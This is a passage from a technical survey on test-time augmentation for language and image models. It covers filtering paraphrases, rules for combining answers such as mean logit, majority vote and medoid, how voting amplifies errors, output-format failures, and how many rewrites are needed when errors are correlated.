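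The check passed 88% of the rewordings for graphs with 12 nodes and 67% for graphs with 24. The appendix also gives the second figure as 14 out of 24, which is 58%. The failures probably overstate the drift, because the extraction can make mistakes and losing one edge doesn't always change the answer to a question such as whether the graph has a cycle.

On the 12-node graphs, spreading 16 calls over different rewordings that had passed the check gave the right number of edges 99% of the time, compared with 89% when all the calls used one rewording. On the 24-node graphs, combining all the responses to the rewordings gave 87% accuracy, compared with 100% for exact rewrites of the same graphs. With only 16 calls, the rewordings reached 74%. The 24-node results leave out 22 of the 100 graphs, for which no rewording passed the check.

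Tahmasebi and Weber attribute the gap between 87% and 100% partly to drift and partly to the rewordings being harder for the model to read than a plain list of edges. The second cause probably matters more, because the check had already removed rewordings with a wrong edge list.

Qwen2.5-7B also wrote its own rewordings. Only 9 in 24 passed the check, and many of those were near duplicates. Spreading the calls over them improved edge counting by 0.7 points, well within the margin of error, but improved counting the edges at one node by 4.6 points. The vote on edge counting was still right on 85% of the graphs, compared with 74% for Phi-4-mini's rewordings, though the comparison is rough because different graphs passed the check in each case. Still, the gain from using a set of rewrites instead of a single one can be small simply because each rewrite is already easy for the model.

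### Fidelity and variety

A paraphraser that copies its input causes no drift, but there is no variation between the copies for averaging to remove. Freer rewrites lead to more varied answers, but they usually drift more. Exact rewrites avoid this trade-off because they can look very different from the input and still have the same right answer.

Disagreement between the answers is a poor measure of useful variety. Kozodoi and colleagues found that the answers disagreed on 37.8% of questions when the rewrites contained typos and on 27.4% when they were paraphrases, yet typos raised accuracy less. They attribute the smaller gain to corrupted meaning, which produces additional wrong answers.

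However, more varied paraphrases don't always drift further from the original meaning. For *SPENCE* (2026), human annotators compared 300 paraphrases of questions about databases with the originals and judged more than 85% equivalent. The paraphrases whose sentence structure had changed most were as faithful as those whose structure had changed least. All the paraphrases had passed a filter, so the result may not hold for unfiltered ones.

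Early work on text had to use crude rewriting tools. In *Test-time Augmentation for Factual Probing*, Kamoda and colleagues (2023) tested seven language models on 12,500 facts from Wikidata, 500 for each of 25 relations such as place of death. They made 29 rewrites of each question by swapping in synonyms, translating it into one of five languages and back, or deleting common words. They then added the probabilities of identical answers. Ensembling raised accuracy for three models and lowered it for four.

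One question was where the philosopher Hans-Georg Gadamer is buried. Translating it into Japanese and back turned it into "Where are the goodly places?" The original wording produced the correct answer, Heidelberg, but the 30 prompts together produced 18 different answers. Seven prompts led to "Erlangen, Germany" and only four to Heidelberg.

Kamoda and colleagues attribute such failures mainly to poor rewrites. But changes in meaning can't be the whole explanation, because the back-translation from German, "Where's Hans-Georg Gadamer buried?", is faithful and still led the model to the wrong answer, Erlangen. When they used GPT-3 to write the paraphrases, ensembling helped all but the largest of the four T5 models.

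O'Brien, Ng and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Black-box Robustness with In-Context Rewriting*, also used a language model to rewrite the inputs. They trained text classifiers on one source and tested them on others. For instance, they trained the sentiment classifier on Amazon reviews and tested it on three other collections. Each prediction combined the original text with four rewrites. The table shows the accuracy of BERT, a small language model, on the unfamiliar texts.

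| Rewrites | Sentiment (%) | Toxicity (%) | News topic (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 52.1 | 53.9 | 88.6 |
| Inserted words | 51.9 | 53.1 | 88.8 |
| Substituted words | 51.8 | 53.4 | 88.9 |
| Back-translation through German | 52.6 | 61.7 | 88.8 |
| Paraphrases by a language model | 54.7 | 64.4 | 89.1 |
| Rewrites in the style of the training texts | 56.9 | 60.8 | 89.8 |

O'Brien and colleagues rank the last method, rewriting in the training style, first, with an average gain for BERT of 4.3 points, or 4.48 in the final version. But in the table, plain paraphrasing has a slightly higher average gain of 4.5 points because it did so well on toxicity. T5, another classifier, also gained more from paraphrases (3.6 points) than from rewrites in the training style (2.8 points). Rewriting only the texts on which BERT was uncertain kept most of the gain and reduced the number of rewrites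 by about 58%.

How faithful a rewrite must be depends on the task. The prompt for the last method included the instruction to "change the details of the text if necessary". Changing details rarely affects the topic of a news article but could change the answer to an arithmetic problem.

Language models may tone down insults when they rewrite them. This may have affected the toxicity results, where only the non-toxic comments benefited. An ensemble over such rewrites would wrongly flag fewer non-toxic comments but miss more toxic ones, and its overall accuracy could still rise.

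Falcon-7B, the largest classifier, lost 3 points on average from rewrites in the training style. This is weak evidence about larger models, because Falcon was often a poor classifier to begin with. It correctly judged whether comments were toxic only 17% of the time, even when they came from the same source as its examples. More recently, Song et al. (2026) reported in *Improving OOD Robustness via Background-Aware Test-Time-Augmentation in Black-Box and Resource Constrained Settings* that more faithful rewrites make classifiers more robust to unfamiliar texts, with less computation.

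### Filtering out bad rewrites

The simplest safeguard is to instruct the paraphraser carefully. Lunardi and colleagues, for example, told theirs to preserve the meaning and avoid negations. A filter then checks the paraphraser's output.

Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, used three filters in a row:

1. A cap on word overlap removes paraphrases that share 80% or more of their words with the original, measured against the shorter text.
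2. A language model judges whether the two questions ask for exactly the same information.
3. A second, smaller model estimates whether each text follows from the other, and the paraphrase must score at least 0.75.

The third check runs in both directions because a paraphrase that drops a condition still follows from the original. The full description of the pen shop implies that pens cost $2 each, but the price alone doesn't imply the discount. Faghih and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini both to write the paraphrases and to judge them, so it may have missed some of its own mistakes. The third check partly guards against this because it uses a different model.

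Human annotators mostly agree with such filters. Faghih and colleagues found 92% to 98% agreement on about 1,250 pairs of questions, and *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) found 96.9% to 98.0% on 1,072 pairs. The second study checked rewrites that had already passed its filter, so its figures suggest that 2% to 3% of the accepted rewrites had drifted from the original. That would seldom change the result of a vote. But filters don't work this well everywhere. People rejected about a third of the rewritten robot instructions that a machine had approved.

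A filter that takes less compute uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. It keeps a rewrite if its embedding is close enough to the original's. Chataigner and colleagues considered such similarity scores and a measure of word overlap. A similarity threshold should catch a mangled question like the one about goodly places. It is less reliable when a paraphrase drops the word "not" or leaves out a discount, because the two texts are otherwise mostly similar.

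If the input has a formal structure, a program can directly compare the structure of the original and the rewrite, as Tahmasebi and Weber did with the edge lists. For a word problem, a program could at least check that the rewrite contains every number from the original.

Checking that a rewrite keeps the original meaning doesn't ensure that the model will do well on it. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Faghih and colleagues found that voting over the original problem and its validated paraphrases was less accurate than using the original wording alone for 12 of 13 models.

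### Learning which transformations are safe

For images and other signals, a system can learn how far it may transform an input. Rommel and colleagues trained a classifier together with a component that chooses which transformations to apply and how strongly. The classifier's errors discourage transformations that destroy the answer, and a second term in the training objective rewards strong transformations. Without that term, the component learned to leave the input unchanged.

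They tested it on noisy waves with frequencies within half a hertz of 2, 4, 6 or 8 hertz. The system learned that it could shift a wave's frequency by about half a hertz without changing its class. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, it reached 93.2% accuracy, compared with 86.6% without any transformations and 93.6% with a standard hand-picked set. Learning the transformations is therefore most useful when nobody knows a good set in advance. This version can't be used with a black-box model because it also trains the classifier.

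A single range for all inputs has to suit the most delicate ones. If it includes lemons, it can't allow the colour changes that would be safe for leaves. Miao and colleagues instead trained a small network that looks at each image and chooses a distribution of transformations for it. The training minimises

(average loss on the transformed images) − λ × (entropy of the distribution).

The loss is high if the transformations remove information the classifier needs, and the entropy is high if they are varied. The weight λ sets the balance between fidelity and variety, and training adjusts it to keep the entropy within chosen limits.

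The first test used pictures of two cartoon characters, where the label also states whether the character is upright or upside down. A picture tilted 40 degrees clockwise can turn another 50 degrees clockwise before it lies on its side, or 130 degrees counterclockwise. The network learned ranges close to these limits for each picture. With the exact limits, two users who submitted the same picture at different tilts would average over the same set of images and get the same prediction, even though the permitted rotations don't form a group.

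They then trained the network to choose crops for ResNet-50, an image classifier whose weights they left unchanged. ResNet-50 correctly classified 80.4% of the images in ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. Averaging over ten random crops lowered this to 79.6%, while averaging over ten learned crops raised it to 81.2%. The random crops probably lowered accuracy because some missed the object.

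The same network also worked for other classifiers without further training. Its crops raised accuracy from 69.7% to 71.0% for ResNet-18 and from 86.3% to 86.5% for XCiT, while random crops lowered accuracy to 67.9% for ResNet-18 and 82.8% for XCiT. A user could therefore train the network on an open model and use its crops with a black-box model. However, both learning methods adjust numerical settings, such as an angle or the position of a crop, and a paraphrase has no such settings.

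## Combining the answers

Once the model has answered every rewrite, the user has to combine the answers into one. Different rules for combining them can produce different results from the same answers, and some rules require information that a black-box model may not return.

### Alignment

Before combining the outputs, the user must align them by mapping each one back to the terms of the original input. If applying a transformation g to the input x changes the correct answer by T, the aligned output of the model f is T⁻¹(f(gx)), where T⁻¹ reverses T.

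Applying T again instead of T⁻¹ is an easy mistake to miss. Mirroring an image twice restores the original, so a test on mirrored images passes either way. A test that rotates four answer options by one place catches the mistake. If the option "heat" moves from A to B, an answer of B should map back to A, but applying T again maps it to C.

In Tahmasebi and Weber's test on science questions from ARC-Challenge, skipping this alignment step cut the accuracy of a vote over sixteen orderings from 94.6% to 24.4%. The model got 91.8% right with the answer options in their original order, so the aligned vote gained about three points. A vote over four orderings reached 93.4%, while a vote over all 24, with three responses to each, reached only 94.8%.

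An accurate model does badly under an unaligned vote, which counts letters without mapping them back to the options they stood for. Random orderings put the correct option at each letter about equally often, so a model that always finds it spreads its votes about evenly over A, B, C and D, as if it were guessing. A model that always answers A because of position bias produces a unanimous vote.

### Five rules

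Suppose there are n aligned outputs. Let pᵢ(c) be the probability that the model gives option c on rewrite i, and let yᵢ be its answer there. Five common rules are:

- **Mean probability:** choose the option with the largest (1/n) Σ pᵢ(c).
- **Mean logit:** choose the option with the largest (1/n) Σ zᵢ(c). The logits zᵢ(c) are the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by their sum.
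- **Majority vote:** choose the option for which yᵢ = c most often. Kozodoi and colleagues break ties at random.
- **Confidence-weighted vote:** add up a weight wᵢ for each answer, such as the probability of that answer, and choose the option with the largest total.
- **Medoid:** choose the output yᵢ with the smallest total distance Σⱼ d(yᵢ, yⱼ) to the others.

For example, suppose a model identifies a tree from five versions of a photograph and returns these probabilities:

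| Versions | Oak | Ash | Elm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 and 2 | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| 3, 4 and 5 | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.48 |

The five rules choose three different trees. The mean-logit scores below are converted back into probabilities. The medoid distance is the sum of the differences between the three probabilities.

| Rule | Oak | Ash | Elm | Choice | What the model must return |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
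| Mean probability | 0.372 | 0.304 | 0.324 | Oak | Every option's probability |
| Mean logit | 0.207 | 0.237 | 0.556 | Elm | Every option's logit or probability |
| Majority vote | 2 | 3 | 0 | Ash | The answer |
| Confidence-weighted vote | 1.80 | 1.50 | 0 | Oak | The answer and a confidence score |
| Medoid (smallest total wins) | 5.28 | 3.52 | none | Ash | An output that can be compared with others |

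Elm has the highest mean logit, although it isn't the first choice on any version. Averaging logits ranks the options by the product of their probabilities, so one value near zero greatly lowers an option's score. Oak and ash each have such values, while elm never falls below 0.09. Ok and colleagues apply the same rule with n = 2 when they multiply an option's probabilities from two orders.

The vote ignores how close ash and elm were. *Are Ensembles Getting Better all the Time?* (2023) points out that a majority vote is itself an average, in which each member gives its chosen option a 1 and every other option a 0. Like the vote, the medoid uses only the answers, and it makes the same choice as the vote if the distance is 0 between identical answers and 1 between different ones. The medoid is more useful for outputs such as robot movements, where the average of two good movements can be a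 bad one.

For the probability of a single event, *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2026), a study of combining forecasts, puts several rules into one formula:

g⁻¹((1/n) Σ g(pᵢ)).

Here g is any continuous function that always rises or always falls, rather than a transformation of the input. Leaving the probabilities unchanged gives the ordinary mean, taking reciprocals gives the harmonic mean, and taking log odds gives the two-option version of the mean logit. For forecasts of 0.9 and 0.5, the three means are 0.70, 0.64 and 0.75.

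The log-odds rule fails if a forecast is exactly 0 or 1, because its log-odds are infinite. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* uses a convention where a single 0 makes the combined forecast 0, unless another forecast is 1, in which case the result is 0.5. If a black-box model returns only answers, a user can estimate its probabilities by querying each rewrite several times. But an option that never appears in four responses to one rewrite gets an estimate of 0, which can make the combined forecast 0 even if the option is common in responses to the other rewrites, so the mean probability is safer for these models.

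If every rewrite gets the same number of responses, averaging the estimated probabilities gives the same answer as a single vote over all the responses. Taking a majority vote within each rewrite, and then across the rewrites, can give a different answer. Suppose a model responds five times to each of three rewrites of a yes-or-no question, and is right three times on the first, three times on the second and never on the third. Voting within each rewrite first gives the right answer, by two rewrites to one, while a single vote gives the wrong answer, by nine responses to six.

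Log loss is convex in both the logits and the probabilities, so both averages do at least as well on it as a randomly chosen rewrite does on average. For squared error, *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) notes that Jensen's inequality gives the same guarantee for the mean probability but not directly for the mean logit. For example, if two rewrites give the correct answer probabilities of 0.5 and 0.01, their average squared error is 0.62. The mean probability has a squared error of 0.56, while the mean logit gives the correct answer a probability of 0.09 and has a squared error of 0.83. In that paper's forecasting tests, averaging logits did not consistently beat averaging probabilities.

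### How a vote amplifies errors

If five independent votes on a two-way question are each right with probability p, the majority is right with probability

10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵.

At p = 0.6 the three terms are 0.346, 0.259 and 0.078, which total 0.68. At p = 0.4 the total is 0.32. Voting raises accuracy when the model is usually right and lowers it when the model is usually wrong. With 25 votes the totals are 0.85 and 0.15.

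This formula applies to a single question even when all the answers come from one model, provided the user draws each rewrite at random and runs the model separately on each. The votes are then independent, and p is the model's accuracy over all versions of that question. But p varies from question to question, which changes the effect of voting. If a model is right 60% of the time on every question, five votes raise its accuracy from 60% to about 68%. If it is always right on a third of the questions and right 40% of the time on the rest, its average accuracy is also 60%, but five votes lower it to about 54%.

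When there are more than two possible answers, the correct one can win with less than half the votes. Tahmasebi and Weber asked Qwen2.5-7B to count the edges of graphs with 24 nodes. A single answer to a random version was right on 38% of the graphs, while a vote over sixteen versions was right on 92%. Wrong counts can be spread over many numbers, so any one of them rarely gets more votes than the correct count.

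A yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so all wrong responses are the same. Tahmasebi and Weber asked four models whether a graph with eight nodes contains a cycle, a closed loop of edges. On graphs without one, the models tended to answer "yes" however the nodes were numbered. The table shows accuracy on 100 graphs. "Greedy" means the model picks the most probable next token at each step, and the two votes use sixteen randomly sampled responses.

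| Model | One greedy answer (%) | Vote on one version (%) | Vote over 16 rewrites (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 76 | 69 | 65 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 56 | 52 | 53 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 70 | 70 | 66 |
| Phi-4-mini | 68 | 83 | 76 |

Both votes fell below the greedy answer for Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Phi-4-mini is an exception, since both votes improved on its greedy answer.

The drop from 76% to 65% for Qwen2.5-7B probably overstates the harm from voting. On graphs without a cycle, its greedy answer was "yes" 48% of the time on the version it happened to get first, but 62% of the time across all sixteen versions. Half of the graphs had a cycle, so its 76% accuracy means it got practically all of those right. If it did so on the other versions too, its greedy accuracy on a typical version would be about 69%, and voting over rewrites would have lowered accuracy by about four points.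 Voting still amplified the bias toward "yes", since 65% accuracy implies that the vote was "yes" on about 70% of the graphs without a cycle, compared with 62% for single greedy answers.

A vote also cannot pick out the versions on which the model happens to be right. For about nine in ten graphs with 24 nodes, Qwen2.5-7B answered the cycle question correctly on at least one of sixteen versions, but the vote was right on half of the graphs, the same as guessing.

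### Corrected and corrupted predictions

An ensemble can raise accuracy overall while turning many correct answers into wrong ones. In *Better Aggregation in Test-Time Augmentation*, Shanmugam, Blalock and colleagues (2020) counted how many answers changed from wrong to right and from right to wrong in image classification. They tested four networks on ImageNet and on Flowers-102, a set of photographs of 102 kinds of flower. Their standard set had 30 versions of each image, combining two mirrorings, five crops and three levels of zoom. An expanded set had 128 versions, including changes of colour, contrast and shape.

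Averaging nearly always raised overall accuracy. But when the standard set changed a label for ResNet-18 on ImageNet, the new label was wrong a little over a third of the time. Accuracy still rose by about 1.7 points. If nearly all the changes were from wrong to right or right to wrong, the ensemble corrected the labels of roughly 3.5% of the images and introduced errors on nearly 2%.

On ImageNet, Shanmugam and colleagues found three patterns in the corruptions. Some images show an object and one of its parts, such as a palace with a dome. Others show two unrelated objects, such as a piano and a trombone. Crops favour whatever is small or away from the centre, so the ensemble's prediction changes from "palace" to "dome", which is a correction or a corruption depending on the dataset's label. The third pattern involves classes that look alike. Leatherback turtles differ from terrapins partly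 in size, which zooming hides, and a close-up of an Egyptian cat's fur looks like a tabby's.

On Flowers-102, the effect of averaging depended on the species. It helped most on roses, probably because crops keep the distinctive texture of their petals. It hurt most on bougainvilleas, probably because crops often cut out the white stamen that identifies them. Without averaging, ResNet-50 was equally accurate on primulas and sword lilies, but averaging helped only on primulas, whose photographs vary less in texture, scale and colour.

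These patterns suggest giving some versions more weight than others. Shanmugam and colleagues replaced the plain average with

score(c) = Σ θₘ,c zₘ(c),

where zₘ(c) is the logit of class c on version m and θₘ,c is a weight that cannot be negative. One form of the method learns a separate weight for every pair of version and class, and a simpler form learns one weight per version. Training adjusts the weights to minimise log loss on labelled images and leaves the classifier alone, so the method works on a black-box model that returns scores. A small set of held-out images decides which form to use.

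The table shows accuracy with the standard set of rewrites. CIFAR-100 and STL-10 are two more collections of small images. The plain average is the mean of the logits.

| Dataset | Network | Original image (%) | Plain average (%) | Learned weights (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flowers-102 | MobileNetV2 | 90.3 | 90.5 | 92.6 |
| Flowers-102 | InceptionV3 | 89.3 | 90.1 | 91.2 |
| Flowers-102 | ResNet-18 | 89.8 | 90.2 | 91.0 |
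| Flowers-102 | ResNet-50 | 91.7 | 92.0 | 92.0 |
| ImageNet | MobileNetV2 | 71.4 | 72.7 | 72.4 |
| ImageNet | InceptionV3 | 69.7 | 72.5 | 72.8 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-18 | 69.4 | 71.0 | 71.1 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 75.8 | 76.9 | 76.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | 7-layer network | 74.2 | 75.5 | 75.9 |
| STL-10 | 5-layer network | 77.9 | 78.6 | 78.5 |

Shanmugam and colleagues report that their method significantly outperforms the alternatives, but its advantage over a plain average comes mostly from Flowers-102, where it is about one point. On ImageNet the advantage averages zero. The method used one weight per version on ImageNet because separate weights for every class would have meant learning 30,000 weights (30 versions times 1,000 classes) from only about 25 labelled images per class.

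On ImageNet, learned weights helped more with the expanded set, where they beat the plain average by about half a point. For ResNet-50, only 37 of the 128 versions kept a weight above zero, so a user could skip the rest to save computation. With the standard set, the ImageNet weights removed the versions with the strongest zoom, which fits the examples of the turtle and the cat. On CIFAR-100, however, the expanded set lowered accuracy from 74.4% to 73.4% with a plain average and to 73.2% with learned weights.

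Shanmugam and colleagues also tried taking each class's highest logit across all the versions, so that the most confident version determines the prediction. With the expanded set, this lowered accuracy in all ten cases, by as much as 10 points. They attribute the drop to the networks' poor calibration, meaning that their confidence doesn't reliably indicate whether they are right. The same problem can affect a confidence-weighted vote.

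Fixed weights also break exact invariance. Suppose the submitted image gets a weight of 0.7 and its mirror image 0.3. If a user submits the mirror image instead, the two outputs swap weights, and the answer may change. An ensemble over the whole orbit remains invariant if each weight, such as the model's confidence, depends only on the output. Fixed weights work only when the same transformations apply to every input. They don't suit paraphrases, because the third paraphrase of one question has no particular relation to the third paraphrase of the next.

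### Open-ended answers

Voting requires a way to tell whether two answers are the same. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) classifies questions by their answer space as closed (as in multiple choice), semi-open (where one answer has several equivalent forms), or open.

With semi-open answers, a literal comparison can split the vote for the most common answer. If five rewrites produce 1/2, 0.5, 50%, 2/3 and 2/3, then 2/3 wins with two votes, although three of the five answers equal one half. Software can fix this for mathematics. To mark answers against the correct ones, Kozodoi and colleagues first convert formulas to a standard notation and compare them as text, then use an algebra program to catch equivalent answers in different forms. The same check could group answers before a vote.

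Whether two open answers are the same may be a matter of degree. "The 1850s" is compatible with both "about 1850" and "1858", but those two are incompatible, so the winner can depend on how one groups the answers. A medoid avoids grouping but needs a distance, and the usual distances between texts also respond to style. In a pilot for *The One-Word Census* (2026), which compares the answers of 105 language models, a measure based on embeddings ranked ernie-4.5 as the model with the most unusual content, but the difference came from length and formatting. When the model had to answer in one word, its answers were more conventional than most. A medoid computed from embeddings may therefore select the most typical format instead of the most typical answer.

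Asking for short answers makes them easier to compare, but it can change them. In the same study, "oak" was the most common tree with or without a one-word limit. When the models had to name a painter in one word, 59% of the answers were Picasso, but when they could answer freely, the most common answer was Vincent van Gogh.

*Efficient Test-Time Scaling for Small Vision-Language Models* (Kaya, Elliott and Papadopoulos, 2025) combines predictions token by token instead of comparing finished answers. The method runs the model on eight versions of an image and its question at the same time. At each step it averages the eight probability distributions for the next token, picks the most probable token, and adds it to all eight texts. Because this produces a single text, the method also works for image captions. It requires access to the next-token probabilities and control over the generation,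 which many black-box services don't offer. All eight versions must also call for the same answer wording. If the options are reordered, for example, the token "A" means something different in each version.

Token averaging raised the mean score of SmolVLM2-2.2B, a small model that takes images and text as input, from 43.8 to 47.9 over nine benchmarks. A vote over the answers to altered inputs scored 40.9, but the gap between the two methods comes from one benchmark. On AI2D, a set of multiple-choice questions about diagrams, the vote scored 3.6, while the unaided model scored 68.5. Guessing would score far higher than 3.6, so the voting step probably misread the answers. On the other eight benchmarks, the vote averaged 45.5 and token averaging 45.2.

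### Rewrites that break the answer format

Rewording a question can change the form of the reply even when the meaning stays the same. In *Paraphrase-Induced Output-Mode Collapse*, Liu and Meng (2026) gave five small language models 150 requests, each in its original wording and five variants. When the original asked for a bare label or a single option, the models often answered the variants in conversational prose instead, even with random decoding switched off. Only about 22% of the replies to these variants contained the correct label as a whole word. Liu and Meng report that the other 78% or so fell outside the set of permitted answers, but because the two figures add up to 100%, the 78% may include some replies that named a wrong label. The kind of task predicted the failures better than the choice of model did.

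Keeping the format instructions in every rewrite is sensible, but it doesn't always ensure that a program can read the replies. In *Probing Instruction Execution Stability of Large Language Models under Semantic Paraphrase*, Maiti and Chowdhury (2026) asked eight open-weight models to sort 4,000 news items into four categories and reply in JSON, a structured text format that programs can read. The researchers worded the instructions in four ways, all with the same requirements. Qwen2.5-7B produced readable JSON for 98.6% of the items under the first wording and 97.9% under another, but only about 31% under the other two. Llama-3-8B ranged from 15% to 96%, while Mistral-7B stayed between 96% and 98%.

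Qwen's choice of category rarely changed with the wording. When Maiti and Chowdhury accepted any reply that clearly named a category, Qwen's answers under the other wordings matched its answers under the first wording 94% to 95% of the time. In one example, the model correctly chose "Sports" but left out the brackets around a list, so a strict parser could not read any of the reply. A vote that used such a parser would have lost more than two thirds of the replies to two of the wordings, although nearly all of them contained a usable answer.

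Strict parsing can even lose every vote. *When Correct Isn't Usable* (2026) describes a test in which Gemma 2-9B had to answer school mathematics problems in JSON. The model wrapped each reply in code fences, so none of the 1,319 replies was valid. Explicitly telling the model not to do this raised the share of usable correct answers from zero to about 80% on a separate set of problems. Another solution would be to remove the fences before parsing.

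Hua and colleagues object to rigid scoring. Kozodoi and colleagues argue that this objection does not apply to their own results, because they read every answer with the same fixed procedure. This makes the comparison between methods fairer, but the procedure can still fail more often on some rewrites than on others.

Sometimes a model's output contains no answer to extract. *An Investigation of Robustness of LLMs in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) renamed the variables in advanced problems and examined cases where a model solved the original but failed the renamed version. It called a case a collapse if the new solution had fewer than 200 characters or was less than a quarter as long as the old one. For Claude Opus 4, 63% of the failures under one confusing kind of renaming were collapses.

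The user must then decide how to count a missing answer. Leaving it out is reasonable if failures are unrelated to the answer. But if the model fails mainly when it would have answered "no", the remaining answers are biased towards "yes". Another option is to enter a neutral value, as *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* does by assigning a failed run a probability of 0.5. If four runs give 0.95 and the fifth fails, the combined probability is 0.86 if probabilities are averaged and about 0.91 if logits are averaged.

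## How many rewrites are needed

Each rewrite requires another query, so a user who can't run every rewrite in the orbit has to decide how many to sample. For a single input, the first few rewrites give most of the benefit, however large the orbit is.

### One input

Suppose the user draws n rewrites independently and uniformly from the group and averages the outputs. Let a be the orbit average, y the correct output, and v² the variance of the model's outputs over the orbit. The n outputs are independent draws from the orbit, so their mean has variance v²/n, and its expected squared error is

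(a − y)² + v²/n.

The model in the earlier example returns 0.9, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5 when the correct output is 1, so (a − y)² is 0.16 and v² is 0.03. The expected squared error is 0.19 with one random rewrite, 0.175 with two and 0.1675 with four, and it never falls below 0.16. In general, n random rewrites achieve on average a share 1 − 1/n of the error reduction from averaging over the full orbit. Two rewrites achieve half of that reduction, four achieve 75%, and sixteen achieve 94%.

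The number of rewrites needed doesn't depend on the size of the group. If a model's probabilities have a standard deviation of 0.2 over the orbit, averaging sixteen rewrites gives a standard error of 0.05, whether the orbit has a thousand versions or a billion billion. *RiSE* (2026), a paper on locating forged parts of images, derives the same 1/√n rate for each pixel of an averaged prediction. Averages over paraphrases converge at this rate too, but to the paraphraser's own average, which includes any drift in meaning.

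If the group is small, it is better to draw without repeats. With repeats allowed, 24 random draws from the 24 orderings of four options will miss about nine orderings on average, because others repeat. Drawing n rewrites without repeats from a group of size |G| multiplies the variance by (|G| − n)/(|G| − 1). This factor is 0.70 for eight of the 24 orderings and zero for all 24.

### Many inputs

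Studies of ensembles often use a different formula, in which extra queries soon stop counting. Suppose n predictions each have variance s², and every pair has correlation r. The variance of their sum consists of n variances of s² and n(n − 1) covariances of rs². Dividing by n² gives the variance of the mean:

(1/n²)[ns² + n(n − 1)rs²] = s²[r + (1 − r)/n].

The mean of m independent predictions has variance s²/m. Setting the two equal gives the *effective number* of predictions:

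m = n/(1 + (n − 1)r).

As n grows, the variance approaches rs² instead of zero, and the effective number approaches 1/r. *Model Capability Dominates* (Nitarach, 2026), a study of voting on olympiad-level mathematics problems, gives the example of eight attempts with a correlation of 0.3, which count as about 2.6 independent attempts. At that correlation, no number of attempts counts as more than about 3.3. The table shows the effective number for other values.

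| Queries | r = 0.1 | r = 0.3 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.9 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1.8 | 1.5 | 1.3 | 1.05 |
| 4 | 3.1 | 2.1 | 1.6 | 1.08 |
| 8 | 4.7 | 2.6 | 1.8 | 1.10 |
| 32 | 7.8 | 3.1 | 1.9 | 1.11 |
| Limit | 10 | 3.3 | 2 | 1.11 |

*Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) derives the same formula for votes, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. In that case s² is p(1 − p), where p is the average accuracy.

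This is consistent with the calculation for one input, where the draws were independent and the variance fell to zero, because the errors are correlated only when the input varies too. Suppose a model's errors on the rewrites of one question are 0.3 and 0.5, equally often, and on the rewrites of another question −0.3 and −0.5. If we know which question we have, the error on one random rewrite doesn't help us predict the error on the next, but if we don't know, we can infer from an error of 0.5 that the next error will be positive too. With the two questions equally common, r is 0.94. As we average over more rewrites, the error approaches 0.4 on the first question and −0.4 on the second, rather than zero.

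In general, r = A/(A + B), where A is the variance across inputs of the model's average error on each input, and B is the average variance of its error across rewrites of the same input. Because s² = A + B, the variance of the mean error over n rewrites is A + B/n. More rewrites shrink B/n but don't change A. If the model's errors have a nonzero mean μ over all inputs, the mean squared error is μ² + A + B/n.

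Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, measured both parts for 15 open-weight models. They used 529 Fermi questions, which ask for rough numerical estimates, and measured errors in powers of ten. Each model answered each question about 350 times. Errors in different answers to the same question, within one run of the experiment, were practically uncorrelated. Across questions, the median r was 0.906, so thirty answers counted as about 1.1 independent answers. Averaging thirty answers reduced the average error by a median of 1.7%. If each model's errors had centred on zero for every question, the reduction would have been 74% to 79%.

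Replacing the mean with a median or a trimmed mean doesn't solve the problem. If adding a constant to every answer adds the same constant to the combined answer, as it does with all three, the combined answer keeps the model's average error on the question.

These experiments repeated the same question instead of rewriting it. Rewrites might remove more error, because part of a model's average error on one wording may be specific to that wording. The data provide slight evidence of this. Some models ran with two versions of the instructions, and differences between runs accounted for up to 11% of the error variance in six models. But one version was better than the other, so this figure doesn't isolate the effect of wording.

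Repeated ratings show a similar limit. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), ten ratings of an item by the same model were equivalent to between one and two independent ratings. By extrapolation, doubling the ratings to twenty would raise the effective number from 1.81 to 1.89 for the least correlated model and leave it at about 1.12 for the most correlated one. Treating the ten ratings as independent would understate the standard error by a factor of 2.7 in the median case. New questions therefore usually improve an estimate of a model's average accuracy more than further versions of the old ones do.

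Confusing the two kinds of correlation can lead to wrong conclusions. Estimating r from the attempts on a single problem gives no information about the model, because the estimator compares the attempts with their own average and so always equals −1/(n − 1). With eight attempts it gives −1/7, however many of them were right. Nitarach estimated r this way for each problem. All 19 estimates were therefore negative, but Nitarach concluded from them that varied prompts had no correlation left to remove.

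The effective number also does not determine how accurate a vote will be. The model in the earlier voting example was always right on a third of the yes-or-no questions and right 40% of the time on the rest. Suppose another model is right 73% of the time on 82% of the questions and never right on the others. Both models have an average accuracy of 60% and a correlation of one third, so no number of votes from either counts as more than three independent votes. Yet as votes are added, the first model's accuracy falls toward 33% and the second's rises toward 82%. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) points out that the accuracy of a vote approaches the share of questions on which the right answer is the model's most common one. The correlations it reports range from 0.53 to 0.97.

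### Exact and approximate invariance

An average over a sample of rewrites still depends somewhat on which version of the input the user submits. Removing that dependence completely can require averaging over the whole group of rewrites. Suppose a model returns 1 on one version and 0 on all the others. A weighted average over a fixed set of rewrites then equals the weight of the rewrite that turns the submitted version into the one that gets a 1. That weight is the same for every submitted version only if all rewrites in the group have equal weight, so the user can't leave any out.

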